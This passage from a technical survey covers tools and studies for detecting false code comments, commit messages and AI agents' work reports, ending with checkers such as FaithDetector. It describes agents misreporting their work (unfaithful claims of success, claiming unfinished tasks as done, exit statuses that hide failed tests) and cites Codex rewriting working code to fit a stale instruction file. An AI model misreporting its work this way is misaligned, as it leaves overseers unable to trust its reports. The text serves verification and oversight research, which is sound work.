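The number 0 satisfies the second formula but not the first, so the documentation is wrong for 0. Random tests might never try 0, but a solver can find such a value from the formulas.

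DRONE can also detect omissions, because it analyzes the code as well as the text. The documentation of `addTab`, which adds a tab to a window, seems to allow any visual component as the tab's content. But if the component is a window, the program throws an exception. The restriction is easy to overlook because `addTab` calls a second method, which calls a third, and only the third contains the check. iComment and @tComment would miss this defect because they rely on translating sentences in the documentation, and none states the restriction.

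*Analyzing APIs documentation and code to detect directive defects* (2017), the original version of this work, covered about 2,000 restrictions in Java's standard library. It found 1,158 defects with a precision of 81.6% and a recall of 82.0%. More than half of the restrictions therefore had a defect, and such a high base rate makes high precision easier to achieve. In the later study by Zhou and colleagues, precision was 76.4% for the standard library, 59.4% for the graphics toolkit JavaFX and 74.7% for Android, with recall between 83.8% and 90.3%.

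DRONE treats the code as correct and suggests corrections to the documentation. Developers rated the accuracy of these suggestions 4.48 out of 5 on average. Treating the code as correct is reasonable for a library with years of testing and use, but not for code an agent has just written.

### Finding comments that a new name would break

The methods so far check a finished program. *Detecting Fragile Comments*, by Ratol and Robillard, presents Fraco, an extension to the programming editor Eclipse that works while a programmer is making a change. When a programmer renames part of a Java program, Eclipse can update the code reliably, because the rules of the language determine what each name refers to. Comments follow no such rules, so replacing a name in them can also replace an ordinary word that happens to match it. For example, the style-checking tool Checkstyle has a class named `Check`.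 If someone renamed it `Rule` and had the editor replace the word in comments too, a comment that begins "Check whether a class" would begin "Rule whether a class" instead.

Fraco flags comments that refer to the old name for the programmer. It first discards comments in parts of the program where that name is not visible. Its matching rules are then stricter for ordinary words and for comments far from the named code. For example, in the comment attached to a method named `copy`, the word alone counts as a reference. Elsewhere, the comment must also mention the method's class or have parentheses after the word, so "Make a copy of this interval" counts as a reference to `copy` in the class `Interval`, but "Make a copy" does not.

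Ratol and Robillard tested Fraco on 600 names from six Java projects. For fields (variables belonging to a class or object), 186 of Fraco's 190 alarms were correct, while Eclipse's option for replacing names in comments was correct in 66 of 240 cases. For class names, both were almost always correct, but Fraco found more of the references in five of the six projects. For method names, which Eclipse's option does not cover, 682 of Fraco's 707 alarms were correct.

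The test probably overstates how many references Fraco finds, because Ratol and Robillard chose names for which Fraco had already found at least one comment, and nobody read every comment for references it had missed. Still, renaming is a common cause of mismatches, and Fraco's rules would have matched the comment that a programmer overlooked in Alluxio.

### Testing a "refactoring only" message

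A commit message can claim that the program's behavior has not changed. A reviewer may then examine the commit less closely, so a false claim of this kind can let a bug through. Suppose the online shop has a function that calculates the average value of an order, and a programmer commits this change with the message "Refactoring only: use the standard library for averages":

```
 def average_order(totals):
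-    if len(totals) == 0:
-        return 0
-    return sum(totals) / len(totals)
+    return statistics.mean(totals)
```

The project already has a test, which passes on both versions:

```
assert average_order([20, 40]) == 30
```

Danglot, Monperrus and colleagues (2019), in *An Approach and Benchmark to Detect Behavioral Changes of Commits*, define a behavioral change as one that a test can reveal by passing on one version and failing on the other. Such a test exists here:

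```
assert average_order([]) == 0
```

The old version returns 0 for an empty list, but the new one stops with an error, because Python's `mean` function does not accept empty lists. This one test proves the message false. On a day without orders, any page that displays the average could crash.

Danglot and colleagues built a tool called DCI to search for such tests in Java projects. It selects existing tests that run the changed lines and modifies their inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or replacing a character in text. It records the old version's results, then runs the same tests on the new version and reports any difference. One commit to the Commons Lang library changed how it writes special characters. An existing test used the word "name", which contains none. DCI changed it to "n/me", and the two versions gave different output.

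The researchers tried DCI on 60 commits known to change behavior, and it found a test that revealed the change for 25 of them (42%). When it only added new checks to existing tests, without changing their inputs, it succeeded for nine. The full search took an average of about 100 minutes per commit. DCI also requires an existing test that runs the changed code, and only about 15% of the commits in the six projects met the conditions for using it.

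A test that reveals a change in behavior therefore disproves the claim "refactoring only", but failing to find one is weak evidence for the claim, since DCI found no such test for 35 commits that did change behavior. DCI would probably miss the shop's bug too. It could change `[20, 40]` to `[21, 40]`, but it doesn't remove items from lists, so it would never try an empty one.

A difference can also be too small to matter. For some prices, the results of the two versions of `average_order` differ by a tiny rounding error. A test for exact equality would fail even though no customer could notice the difference, so a person has to decide whether it makes the message misleading.

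In one case, software can confirm the claim without a search. If a commit is supposed to change only comments and layout, a program can remove these from both versions and check that the remaining code is identical.

### Documentation linters and what they miss

iComment, @tComment, DRONE, Fraco and DCI were research prototypes. Programmers more often use linters, tools that check source code against a list of fixed rules. Danglot and colleagues cite a study of 20 GitHub projects in which checkers for coding guidelines were the most common type of code analysis among the automatic checks that run on each change.

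Documentation linters apply such rules to comments, typically checking whether a comment describes every input and whether the names in it match those in the code. Tan, Marinov and colleagues mention an early example, Doc Check, which finds missing and incomplete Javadoc tags. Java's standard tools now include a similar checker called DocLint.

These checks test form more than truth. A linter could report that the comment on `buyers` does not describe the input `orders`, but it could not report that the word "list" has become false. The programmer could have made that claim checkable by declaring the result's type in the code, as in `def buyers(orders) -> list:`. A type checker would then have reported an error when the function began to return a set. Python's doctest tool runs the examples in a function's documentation and compares the results with those given there. In both cases, the programmer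 writes the claim in a form that software can check without interpreting English.

These methods still cannot check most claims in ordinary prose. Linux had about a million lines of comments, from which iComment extracted 1,209 rules. Its templates can miss even harmful comments. The two Mozilla comments that had caused new bugs described certain network functions as always waiting for an operation to finish, but whether they wait depends on a setting. iComment had no template for such a statement, and the researchers found the comments by reading Mozilla's bug reports.

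### Claims in work reports that a rule can settle

iComment needed elaborate language processing because comments express rules in many ways. Some claims in an agent's report are easier to translate because they name a file, a number or a command. The following checks need only the diff, the execution record and the ability to run tests:

| Claim | Exact check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
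| "I made the change" | The diff is not empty | The change may be the wrong one |
| "Updated `cart.py` and `invoice.py`" | Both files are in the diff | The edit to one may be trivial |
| "Changed no other files" | The diff contains only the named files | Effects on files that use the changed code |
| "Added a test for the bug" | The diff adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new | Other inputs that trigger the bug |
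| "Ran the full test suite, and it passed" | The log shows the full command after the last edit, with exit status 0 | Behavior that the tests don't cover |

An exit status is a number that a command returns when it ends, and by convention zero means success. The check has to include the exact command, because an agent may have run only some of the tests. The agent may also have passed the test output through a second command to shorten it, and the log may then contain the second command's exit status, which can be zero even if every test failed.

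Checking an added test involves running the code, because you cannot tell from the diff alone whether the test would ever fail. Danglot and colleagues note that many commits include no test that would pass this check.

Claims about purpose, completeness and cause are much harder to verify. If an agent says it changed a timeout "to make checkout more reliable", the diff shows the new value but not the reason for choosing it. Checking a claim of completeness requires a list of everything that should have changed. Software can sometimes produce one, for example by finding every use of a renamed function. OverclaimBench had a fixed list of files to review. But no such list exists for a claim like "handled all the edge cases".

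Checking a claim about a cause usually requires an experiment. Suppose an agent reports that a slow database caused an error and that it fixed the error by adding a delay. A test that fails without the delay and passes with it shows that the delay helps, but not that the database was slow. A delay would also help if two parts of the program had started in the wrong order. To test the explanation, the agent would have to change only the database's speed.

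### Why exact checks should come first

Checks like those in the table take little time, apart from running tests, and a persuasively written report cannot influence them. Their alarms are also easy to act on. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that a report names a file that is not in the diff, and if the diff is empty, subtler checks of how well the report describes it are unnecessary.

Running exact checks first can save work, as the example of 1,000 descriptions, 200 of them mismatched, shows. Used alone, a slower checker with 90% recall and 85% specificity raises 300 alarms that somebody has to investigate. Suppose exact checks first find 80 of the mismatches without any false alarms. The slower checker then examines the other 920 descriptions and, if its error rates stay the same, raises 108 correct alarms and 120 false ones. That leaves 228 alarms to investigate instead of 300, and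 the two stages together catch 188 mismatches instead of 180.

However, the slower checker's precision falls from 60% to 47% because the exact checks have removed some of the mismatches it would have caught. Its recall may also fall, since the remaining mismatches are probably harder to detect. A team that runs exact checks first should therefore measure its slower checker on descriptions that have passed them.

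## Checking with models trained on past changes

Researchers have trained models to check comments that fit no template, using examples of accurate and outdated comments. Training takes thousands of examples, too many to label by hand, so researchers derive the labels from version control histories.

### How a project's history supplies the labels

Panthaplackel and colleagues searched the histories of open-source Java projects for commits in which a programmer modified a method that had a comment. They paired the old comment with the new code and chose the label according to what the programmer had done:

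| What the programmer changed | Label for the old comment with the new code |
|---|---|
| Code and comment | Inconsistent |
| Code only | Consistent |

The assumption is that programmers edit a comment when a code change would make it false, and otherwise leave it alone. *CCISolver* (Zhong, Huo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this holds. A programmer renamed a method's input from `instant` to `partial` and changed its description from "the instant to compare to" to "the partial to compare to". The old description doesn't fit the new code, so the label "inconsistent" is right. In an example from Alluxio, a programmer changed the type of an input called `key` but not its purpose. The comment was left unchanged and was still true, so the label "consistent" is right.

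### Two ways for a label to be wrong

Programmers also edit comments that are still true. In another of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a programmer shortened "Removes the account with the primary key from the database" to "Removes the account from the database". If the code changed in the same commit, the old comment gets the label "inconsistent", even though it was still true.

This error is common. Zhong and colleagues read 600 examples labeled inconsistent in Panthaplackel and colleagues' data and judged 274 of them (45.67%) to be mislabeled. In 219 of the 274, the programmer had only added or removed information. Panthaplackel and colleagues had checked a sample and found that 26% to 28% of the examples labeled inconsistent were mislabeled or otherwise unusable. The two estimates may differ partly because people disagree about whether a comment that lacks a detail is inconsistent.

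The opposite error occurs when a programmer should have edited a comment but didn't. The programmer who made `buyers` return a set left the comment about a list unchanged, so this method of labeling would count the comment as consistent. *Just-In-Time Obsolete Comment Detection and Update*, by Liu, Xia and colleagues, describes a real case from Apache Kafka, a system for handling streams of data. A comment said that a method returned measurements from the program's consumer clients. Two later changes added measurements from other kinds of client, but neither updated the comment, which remained incomplete for eight months. The labeling method would have marked the comment "consistent" for both changes.

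The second error is worse for a checker because the mislabeled examples are the mismatches it is supposed to find. In training, the model learns to let them through. In testing, if the model correctly flags one, the alarm counts as a mistake. People can notice the first error when they read the alarms, but they have no reason to read examples where the model's prediction and the label are both "consistent".

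Panthaplackel and colleagues found that 8% to 12% of the sampled examples labeled consistent were mislabeled or unusable. Before balancing the data, they had 161,483 examples labeled consistent and 21,218 labeled inconsistent. If only 4% of the first group were missed updates, it would contain about 6,500 hidden mismatches. The researchers tried to limit the problem by using popular projects, which they assumed to be well maintained, but popular projects such as Kafka can also miss updates.

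### From hand-made features to a neural network

An early model by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) used 64 features, which are facts about each change that software can compute. Some described the code change, such as whether it affected a `while` loop, and others described the comment, such as its length. A third group measured how similar the comment was to the code, since a drop in similarity after a change suggests that the comment is out of date. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

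Panthaplackel and colleagues instead trained neural networks to learn useful patterns directly from the text and code. Their dataset has 40,688 examples from 1,518 projects, half with each label. It covers three kinds of Javadoc comment: the one-sentence summary of a method, the descriptions of its inputs, and the description of its result. No project contributed to both the training and the test data, so a model could not score well just by memorizing a project's conventions.

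The networks receive a code change as a sequence of edits. For the `buyers` function, the sequence for the changed line would look roughly like this:

```
keep      return
replace   [   with   {
keep      order.customer_id for order in orders
replace   ]   with   }
```

One network reads the comment and this sequence in order and represents each word or symbol as a list of numbers that reflects its context. For each word in the comment, it calculates which parts of the edit are most relevant, then combines the results into a probability that the comment is inconsistent. A second network reads the code as a tree of its grammatical structure, and a hybrid uses both the sequence and the tree. The researchers also tried adding hand-made features, such as whether a word in the comment also occurs in the code.

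For a more reliable test, one of the researchers checked examples by hand and kept 300 with correct labels, 50 of each label for each kind of comment. The results below are for these 300. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Code it uses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence network | New code only | 58.9% | 68.0% | 63.0 |
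| Word-overlap rule | Edit | 77.7% | 72.0% | 74.7 |
| Random forest of 2018 | Edit | 77.6% | 74.0% | 75.8 |
| Sequence network | Edit | 83.8% | 79.3% | 81.5 |
| Hybrid network with added features | Edit | 92.3% | 82.4% | 87.1 |

The random forest is a reconstruction that uses 55 of the original 64 features, because the others did not apply to this data. The original model was also designed for comments inside methods, so the comparison puts the random forest at a disadvantage.

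### What the old code adds

The two sequence networks have the same design, so the 18.5-point difference between them comes from including the edit in the input. Without the edit, the network was barely useful. Its F1 score of 63.0 was lower than the 66.7 a checker would get by flagging every comment, since half of the test examples are inconsistent.

The word-overlap rule, which needs no training, flags a comment if any word in it matches something the change deleted or replaced. It catches the renamed `instant` but would miss the mistake in `buyers`, where the edit replaced only brackets and the comment contains the word "list". Even so, the rule did better than every network given only the new code. For a supervisor, a simple check at the time of the change may therefore work better than a sophisticated one later.

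The size of the advantage depends on the kind of comment, however. Panthaplackel and colleagues also tested each kind separately, both on the cleaned examples and on the full test set of 3,944 with its uncorrected labels. The table gives the F1 score of the best method of each type:

| Comment describes | New code only, cleaned | Edit, cleaned | New code only, full | Edit, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
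| The result | 79.4 | 82.0 | 84.1 | 81.3 |
| An input | 93.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 92.4 |
| The whole method | 68.8 | 89.5 | 68.9 | 70.6 |

Using the edit made little difference when checking descriptions of results, probably because Java code states the result's type. For descriptions of inputs, the best method that didn't use the edit was a simple rule that the description must begin with the input's name. This rule did well partly because the researchers included only changes to an input's name or type.

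The edit helped most with summaries, which are closest to the free prose of a commit message or work report. But the benefit is large only in the cleaned sample, which has just 100 summaries, and almost disappears in the full test set. The labels for summaries were the least reliable in that set, which could have hidden a real difference. The case for checking descriptions when the code changes is therefore good, but for ordinary prose it rests on few examples.

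When cleaning the test, the researcher removed any example found to have a wrong label instead of relabeling it. The test therefore contains mismatches that a programmer corrected in the same commit, but none that a programmer overlooked. Overlooked mismatches might be harder for a model to detect, since whatever caused a person to miss them could also cause a model to miss them.

The balanced test also makes precision look better than it would be in use. Before balancing, 11.6% of the examples were labeled "inconsistent". With that proportion, the best model's error rates would give a precision of about 61%, not 92.3%.

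Detection also helps decide when to rewrite a comment automatically. An earlier model by the same group rewrote nearly every comment it received, and its output exactly matched the correct comment in 25.9% of the cleaned examples. Leaving every comment alone would have scored 50%. When the researchers used a detector to decide which comments to rewrite, the score rose to 62.3%.

### Later models

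Researchers have since built larger datasets and extended the method to other kinds of comments. Liu and colleagues collected more than four million examples and combined a detector with a model that rewrites the comments the detector flags. The rewritten comment exactly matched the programmer's own in 41.8% of flagged cases.

In *Are your comments outdated?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the 2018 random forest into a tool called CoCC, which covers comments above methods as well as inside them. On 83,916 changes from 22 Java projects, CoCC had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 78.9%. Its F1 score was 85.0, compared with 81.7 for the earlier version.

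Part of CoCC's score may come from something other than detecting mismatches. When the researchers gave the random forest only features of the comment, such as its share of nouns and whether it contained "TODO", precision was still 74.4%, compared with about 17% for flagging changes at random. A model without access to the code cannot tell whether a comment matches it, so it must have learned which comments programmers tend to edit. The share of examples with edited comments also differed between projects, from 3% in one to 68% in another. The researchers used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. If changes from the same project were in both parts, the model could have scored higher by recognizing the project.

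Gao and colleagues applied the same approach to TODO comments, using the histories of 10,000 popular Python repositories and 10,000 in Java. They treated a task as finished if a commit deleted a TODO comment near the changed code, and as unfinished if the comment stayed. Their model, TDCleaner, takes the code change, the TODO comment and the commit message as input. The message can help when the code is hard to interpret. For example, one TODO comment was a request to "decouple" two parts of a program, and the commit message described the change as reducing coupling.

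One of the paper's examples shows how the labels can be wrong. The TODO comment says to handle the "sort and order parameters" of a request. The commit makes the program copy all of the request's parameters, and its message says that it forwards "all params". The programmer seems to have finished the task and forgotten the comment, which is the mistake TDCleaner is meant to detect, but the task is labeled "unfinished".

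TDCleaner can still find TODO comments that are outdated. Gao and colleagues reported 18 to developers, who had confirmed and removed nine by publication. Their confirmation is better evidence than a score based on historical labels, because the developers judged comments they had previously overlooked.

### Cleaner labels and a test on real code

Several groups have tried to correct the labels. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Data Quality Matters*, changed 0.22% of the labels in an existing dataset and removed 15% of the examples. The accuracy of existing detectors then improved by up to 10.7%.

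Zhong and colleagues cleaned Panthaplackel and colleagues' data more thoroughly by removing trivial edits, such as spelling corrections, and then having three large language models vote on whether the remaining mismatches were real. This left 22,360 examples. When they retrained and retested older detectors on the cleaned data, the F1 score of the hybrid network with features rose from 82.0 to 87.2.

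Part of this increase probably comes from an easier test, since the researchers also cleaned the test examples. GPT-4o improved by a similar amount, from 77.2 to 82.8, although they had not trained it on either dataset. It was also one of the three voters, which may have helped it. The cleaning targeted comments wrongly labeled inconsistent, so it did not fix missed updates among the examples labeled consistent.

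A test on real code had a much worse result. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) tested C4RLLaMA, a language model that other researchers had trained further on Panthaplackel and colleagues' data. They used it for post hoc checking of 500 Java methods and their comments as they stood in popular projects, and it flagged all 500. In samples they checked by hand, its precision was 83% on the original data but only 8% on the real code.

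Xu, Wahab and colleagues point out that the mismatches in the training data never existed in any saved version of a project. Each one combines an old comment with new code, but the programmer had replaced that comment in the same commit. This may explain part of the failure, though probably not all of it, because the examples labeled consistent did come from real versions and the model still flagged every real comment. The model may have reacted to some superficial difference, such as formatting. Its high score on historical data did not predict how it would perform on a current project. The test did not cover just-in-time checking.

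### Applying these models to agents' changes

Version control keeps the old and new code whether a person or an agent makes the change, so seeing both should help in checking agents' changes too. But it helps only if the comment was true of the old code, and a file newly written by an agent has no old code to compare.

These models also evaluate only the old comment. If an agent changes a function and rewrites its comment, the model can detect that the old comment needed replacing, but not whether the new one is true. Researchers could assume that human authors' replacements were correct. That assumption is risky for agents, because most of their false statements are already false when written.

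The labels are less likely to carry over to agents' changes than the advantage of seeing the edit. They depend on authors usually correcting a comment when it becomes false and otherwise leaving it alone. If agents overlook outdated comments more often than people do, which nobody has measured, more of those comments will be labeled "consistent". Agents can also reword true comments with almost no effort, which would cause more true comments to be labeled "inconsistent".

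An agent may even change the code to fit an outdated text. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects whose instruction file for agents, AGENTS.md, contradicted the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this experiment, and Codex stopped when the researchers added one sentence to make agents follow the code. If an agent did the same with an outdated comment, the historical label would be "consistent". The label would be correct, but the agent would have broken the program to make the code match the comment.

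Agents' changes also look different from the training data. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests differ from people's in size and in how the changes are spread over commits and files. Most of the models described here were trained on Java code, and the comments in Panthaplackel and colleagues' data average only about ten words. Agents work in many languages and, at least in commit messages, often write much longer texts. TDCleaner also uses the commit message as evidence, so if an agent falsely claims there to have finished a task, the model may recommend deleting the TODO comment.

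No published study appears to have taken a detector trained on human changes and tested it on changes made by agents. Gong and colleagues note that very few studies had examined mismatches in agents' pull request descriptions. AIDev already contains the diffs needed for such a test. People would have to read and label the comments, including those the agent left unchanged, because labels taken from the agents' own edits would repeat the error the test is meant to measure.

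## Checking with large language models

A large language model can check a description without templates or labeled examples of past changes. The user gives it the description and a record, such as the diff, and asks in ordinary language whether the two agree. This works for almost any kind of claim, and the model can explain its answer. But the explanation is also text from a language model, so it can contain false statements.

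### Too many alarms about comments

In 2024, *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* reported that GPT-3.5, after a little extra training, detected outdated comments in a public dataset better than earlier neural networks. On ordinary code, however, models without special instructions flag most functions as inconsistent with their documentation. For DocPrism, Xu and colleagues asked two models to find inconsistencies in 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular projects. Llama 3.1 flagged 90% to 97% of the functions, depending on the prompt and programming language, and GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91%.

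Many of these alarms were about real gaps that did not matter. Code nearly always does more than its documentation mentions, and the models flagged the missing details. For example, one function in Tesseract moves to the start of a list before it looks up an item. Its documentation did not mention this, but nobody who uses the function needs to know it. Telling the model to ignore such omissions barely helped. It still flagged 98% of the 52 Python functions in a test set.

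DocPrism gives the model a separate place to put the omissions. The model first summarizes the documentation and the code, then answers three yes-or-no questions and explains each "yes":

1. Does the documentation promise something that the code does not do?
2. Does the documentation contradict the code?
3. Does the code do something that the documentation does not mention?

Ordinary software then deletes the answers to the third question. With this method, Llama 3.1 flagged only 14% to 19% of the functions, depending on the language.

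The researchers read all 337 flagged functions and confirmed a mismatch in 211, a precision of 63%. In one mismatch, the documentation described a function as returning the highest index plus one, but the code did not add the one. The researchers did not read the functions that DocPrism did not flag, so its recall on this set is unknown. On the 52 Python functions, all of which they had labeled, DocPrism flagged seven, five of them correctly, and missed one or two mismatches.

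The confirmed mismatches amount to 11% of all functions, far more than the 0.8% of inline comments that Jabrayilzade and colleagues judged misleading. A whole function's documentation usually contains more claims than an inline comment, and Xu and colleagues also counted small discrepancies, such as an input that the code never uses. The base rate for one kind of comment therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

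In 48% of DocPrism's false alarms, the model misinterpreted the code or the documentation. In another 35%, it lacked information about what some other function did. For example, according to its documentation, one function printed "bug information", and its code called `info()` to get it. The prompt did not include the code of `info()`, so the model reported that the bug information was missing. Adding the code of such functions to the prompt might prevent some of these alarms.

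*Towards Automated Detection of Inline Code Comment Smells* (Oztas, Torun and Tüzün, 2025) offers some evidence that relevant code helps a model classify comments. GPT-4's accuracy at sorting comments into types of problem, such as misleading or vague, rose from 34% to 55% when the researchers supplied the lines each comment referred to. Part of the gain may be artificial, because for three types, including TODO comments, they entered "NA" in place of code, and this could have revealed the type.

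A large model is not always necessary. Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, gave a smaller model, CodeT5+, a structured version of each code change. On two public datasets, it did 4.18% to 10.94% better than larger models that had also received extra training. Zhong and colleagues use a small model to screen every comment and a large one to rewrite only those that the small one flags. This saves money, but any mismatch that the small model misses never reaches the large one.

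### Seven ways to falsify a commit message

To get false commit messages for testing models, Zhang and colleagues took 50,000 commits from Apache projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 falsify each message in one of seven ways. To illustrate these, suppose a commit to the online shop's code has this accurate message: "Cart: add an empty-order check to `checkout()` in `cart.py` to prevent a crash, and log failed payments." The last column of the table gives the average share of false messages that six models caught when given a plain prompt.

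| What is falsified | Example | False messages in the test | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| File name | `cart.py` becomes `invoice.py` | 189 | 73% |
| Component | "Cart" becomes "Search" | 5,242 | 69% |
| Extra change | Adds "and email the customer" | 4,140 | 66% |
| Operation | "add" becomes "remove" | 6,856 | 66% |
| Missing change | Leaves out "and log failed payments" | 176 | 64% |
| Function name | `checkout()` becomes `refund()` | 381 | 61% |
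| Purpose | "to prevent a crash" becomes "to speed up checkout" | 2,983 | 47% |

Some of the original messages may have been false, and some of the falsified ones may still have been true, so Claude wrote its own message for each diff and compared it with the others. An original stayed in the test only if it meant the same as Claude's message. A falsified message stayed only if Claude's message agreed with the original and disagreed with the falsified version. This left 32,160 original messages and 19,967 falsified ones. The researchers read 700 of these falsified messages and found that 694 were false.

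The filtering probably made the test easier than real checking. It removed more than a third of the original messages, including any whose meaning Claude could not work out from the diff. The remaining commits were also small, averaging 36 lines of diff and 85 characters of message, whereas agents often write much more.

### Two swapped results

Six models with publicly available weights judged every commit five times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. In the detailed results, the models caught an average of 64% of false messages and correctly passed 86% of sound ones, but the researchers swap these two figures when they report them.

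The paper gives each model's detection rate for each type of false message. Multiplying gpt-oss-20B's rates by the number of messages of each type gives 15,958 caught out of 19,967, or 79.92%. But 79.92% is the figure that the paper prints as this model's specificity, the share of sound messages it passed. The same calculation reproduces the printed specificity of the other five models, to within rounding. The overall accuracy also fits only if the two columns are swapped. Sound messages make up 61.7% of the test, and gpt-oss-20B's printed recall is 89.14%:

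0.617 × 89.14% + 0.383 × 79.92% = 85.6%

This is the accuracy that the paper reports. The corrected results are below, with precision recalculated to match:

| Model | False messages caught (recall) | Sound messages passed (specificity) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 79.9% | 89.1% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 73.1% | 89.5% | 81% |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.9% | 81.7% | 68% |
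| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59.8% | 84.6% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 88.1% | 54% |
| Average | 63.8% | 86.0% | 72% |

The models therefore missed more than a third of the false messages on average. The correction also reverses the advice about particular models. Zhang and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B as raising too many false alarms, but its main fault was accepting 78% of the false messages. They credit Kimi K2 with few false alarms, but its strength was catching false messages, and it wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones, more than any other model except Qwen3. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and current models may do better.

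### Examples, step-by-step reasoning and extra context

Zhang and colleagues also tried three common ways to improve a model's answers. In the first, the prompt included one sound and one false message as examples. In the second, it told the model to reason in steps: understand the message, analyze the diff, compare them, list discrepancies and decide. In the third, the diff came with 20 lines of surrounding code. The averages for the six models, again with the two columns corrected, were as follows:

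| Prompt | False messages caught | Sound messages passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.8% | 86.0% | 77.5% |
| With two examples | 61.2% | 89.3% | 78.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 70.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |
| With surrounding code | 60.6% | 87.2% | 77.0% |

The two examples raised every model's accuracy, but five of the six models caught fewer false messages. These five accepted more messages, both true and false, which raises accuracy when most messages are true. The choice of examples may have contributed. The false one described a new sorting algorithm when the diff only made a text comparison ignore capitalization, so the models may have learned to look for equally blatant errors.

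One case fits this explanation. A message in the Apache project Weex said that the programmer had added a parent to `renderObject`, but the diff added it to `domObject`. Kimi K2 caught the error with the plain prompt, but with the examples it dismissed the difference as "likely a terminology issue". Its answer to the plain prompt also raised a second objection, which was mistaken. Someone who acts on a reported error therefore has to check the model's reasons as well as its verdict.

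Step-by-step reasoning made the models' answers two to three times as long in most cases, and its effects varied widely. Kimi K2 went from catching 85% of false messages to 92%, but the share of sound messages it passed fell from 83% to 78%. Llama 3.1 8B went from catching 22% of false messages to 70%, but wrongly flagged almost half of the sound ones. Three other models caught fewer false messages. Including surrounding code also lowered the number caught by five of the six models, perhaps because it distracted them from the changed lines. A team needs to measure both kinds of error for the model it uses, because a more elaborate prompt isn't necessarily better.

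### Why a stated purpose is hardest to check

With the plain prompt, a false purpose was the hardest error to catch for every model except Qwen3, which did slightly worse on function names. The gpt-oss-20B model caught only 52% of false purposes, while Kimi K2 caught 67%, and 82% with step-by-step reasoning.

In a commit to the database Apache Doris, a programmer removed a debugging line that could make a function return zero. The falsified message gave the purpose as "improved monitoring". Zhang and colleagues looked up the original commit and found that the real purpose was to fix a bug the line could cause. The models did not reach the right verdict with any of the prompts. The false purpose was plausible and nothing in the diff contradicted it, so they failed more from lack of evidence than from lack of ability. They also had to choose between "consistent" and "inconsistent". In practice,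 a checker could have a third answer, "the diff does not show this", so that the supervisor would know to look at the bug report.

The results are more encouraging for claimed changes that are not in the diff, which Gong and colleagues found to be the most common mismatch in agents' pull requests. gpt-oss-20B caught 96% of these "extra change" messages, and Kimi K2 caught 94%. The average was only 66% because the weaker models did badly. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, caught 17%.

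### Invented claims in review comments

Language models can also invent details when they describe or review a change, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) studied this in generated commit messages and review comments, and tested automatic measures for detecting it, such as a model's uncertainty about its own words. Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluJudge* that such measures worked poorly for review comments, so they had a second model compare each comment with the diff.

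HalluJudge treats a review comment as hallucinated if it makes any claim that the diff does not fully support. In one example, an AI reviewer at the software company Atlassian recommended calling `isPresent()` on a value. That function exists only for a type of container called `Optional`, but the diff called `length()` on the value, which showed that it was plain text, so the advice would not have worked. HalluJudge identified the mistake and cited the `length()` call as evidence.

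The researchers tested four prompts on 143 comments, 32 of which people had labeled as hallucinated. With the simplest prompt, the model gave each comment a score from 0 (fully supported) to 4 (completely unsupported). The most elaborate prompt, called tree of thoughts, had the model write arguments for and against the comment being supported, match each claim to lines of the diff, and check whether the comment went beyond the change. With Gemini 3, precision, recall and F1 score were all 0.85 for this prompt, compared with an F1 score of 0.82 for the simplest one. The simplest prompt cost about $0.009 per comment and the most elaborate about $0.014. GPT-5.1 did worse than Gemini 3 with every prompt.

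The published figures don't show how many hallucinated comments HalluJudge would catch. The recall of 0.85 is probably an average that includes the sound comments, because neither 27 nor 28 out of the 32 hallucinated comments gives 0.85 (27 gives 0.84 and 28 gives 0.88). If it is the share of all 143 comments that the model judged correctly, a checker that approved everything would score 0.78.

The researchers also tested HalluJudge on 557 comments that developers had rated. Of the comments it approved, 67% to 72% had a thumbs-up, which the researchers interpret as good agreement with developers. But 66% of all the rated comments (370) had a thumbs-up, so HalluJudge's approval was only a weak sign that developers liked a comment. HalluJudge flagged 35% to 47% of the comments that developers liked, and using it as an automatic filter would have removed them. Some of these flags may have been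 correct, because developers can like a comment that contains an unsupported claim.

### FaithDetector: checking each claim in a work report

To check work reports against the session's records, Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It works as follows:

1. It receives the complete report and the record of the session up to that point. The researchers withhold everything later, since a user's complaint would give the answer away.
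2. It picks out the claims in the report that the record could confirm or contradict.
3. It compares each claim with the relevant part of the record. The types of false claim that the researchers had found earlier guide this step. For a claim of success, for example, it considers which parts of the task and which conditions the evidence covers.
4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, quotes the claim and the evidence, and gives a reason.

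For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and records and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, using labels that one researcher had assigned and another had verified.

| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Faithful claims passed (specificity) | 97.76% | 95.83% |
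| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

These rates imply that about 483 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught about 420 of them and wrongly flagged about 42 faithful ones, while the plain question caught about 288 and wrongly flagged about 78. FaithDetector reduced both kinds of error, whereas the prompts for commit messages mostly reduced one kind while increasing the other.

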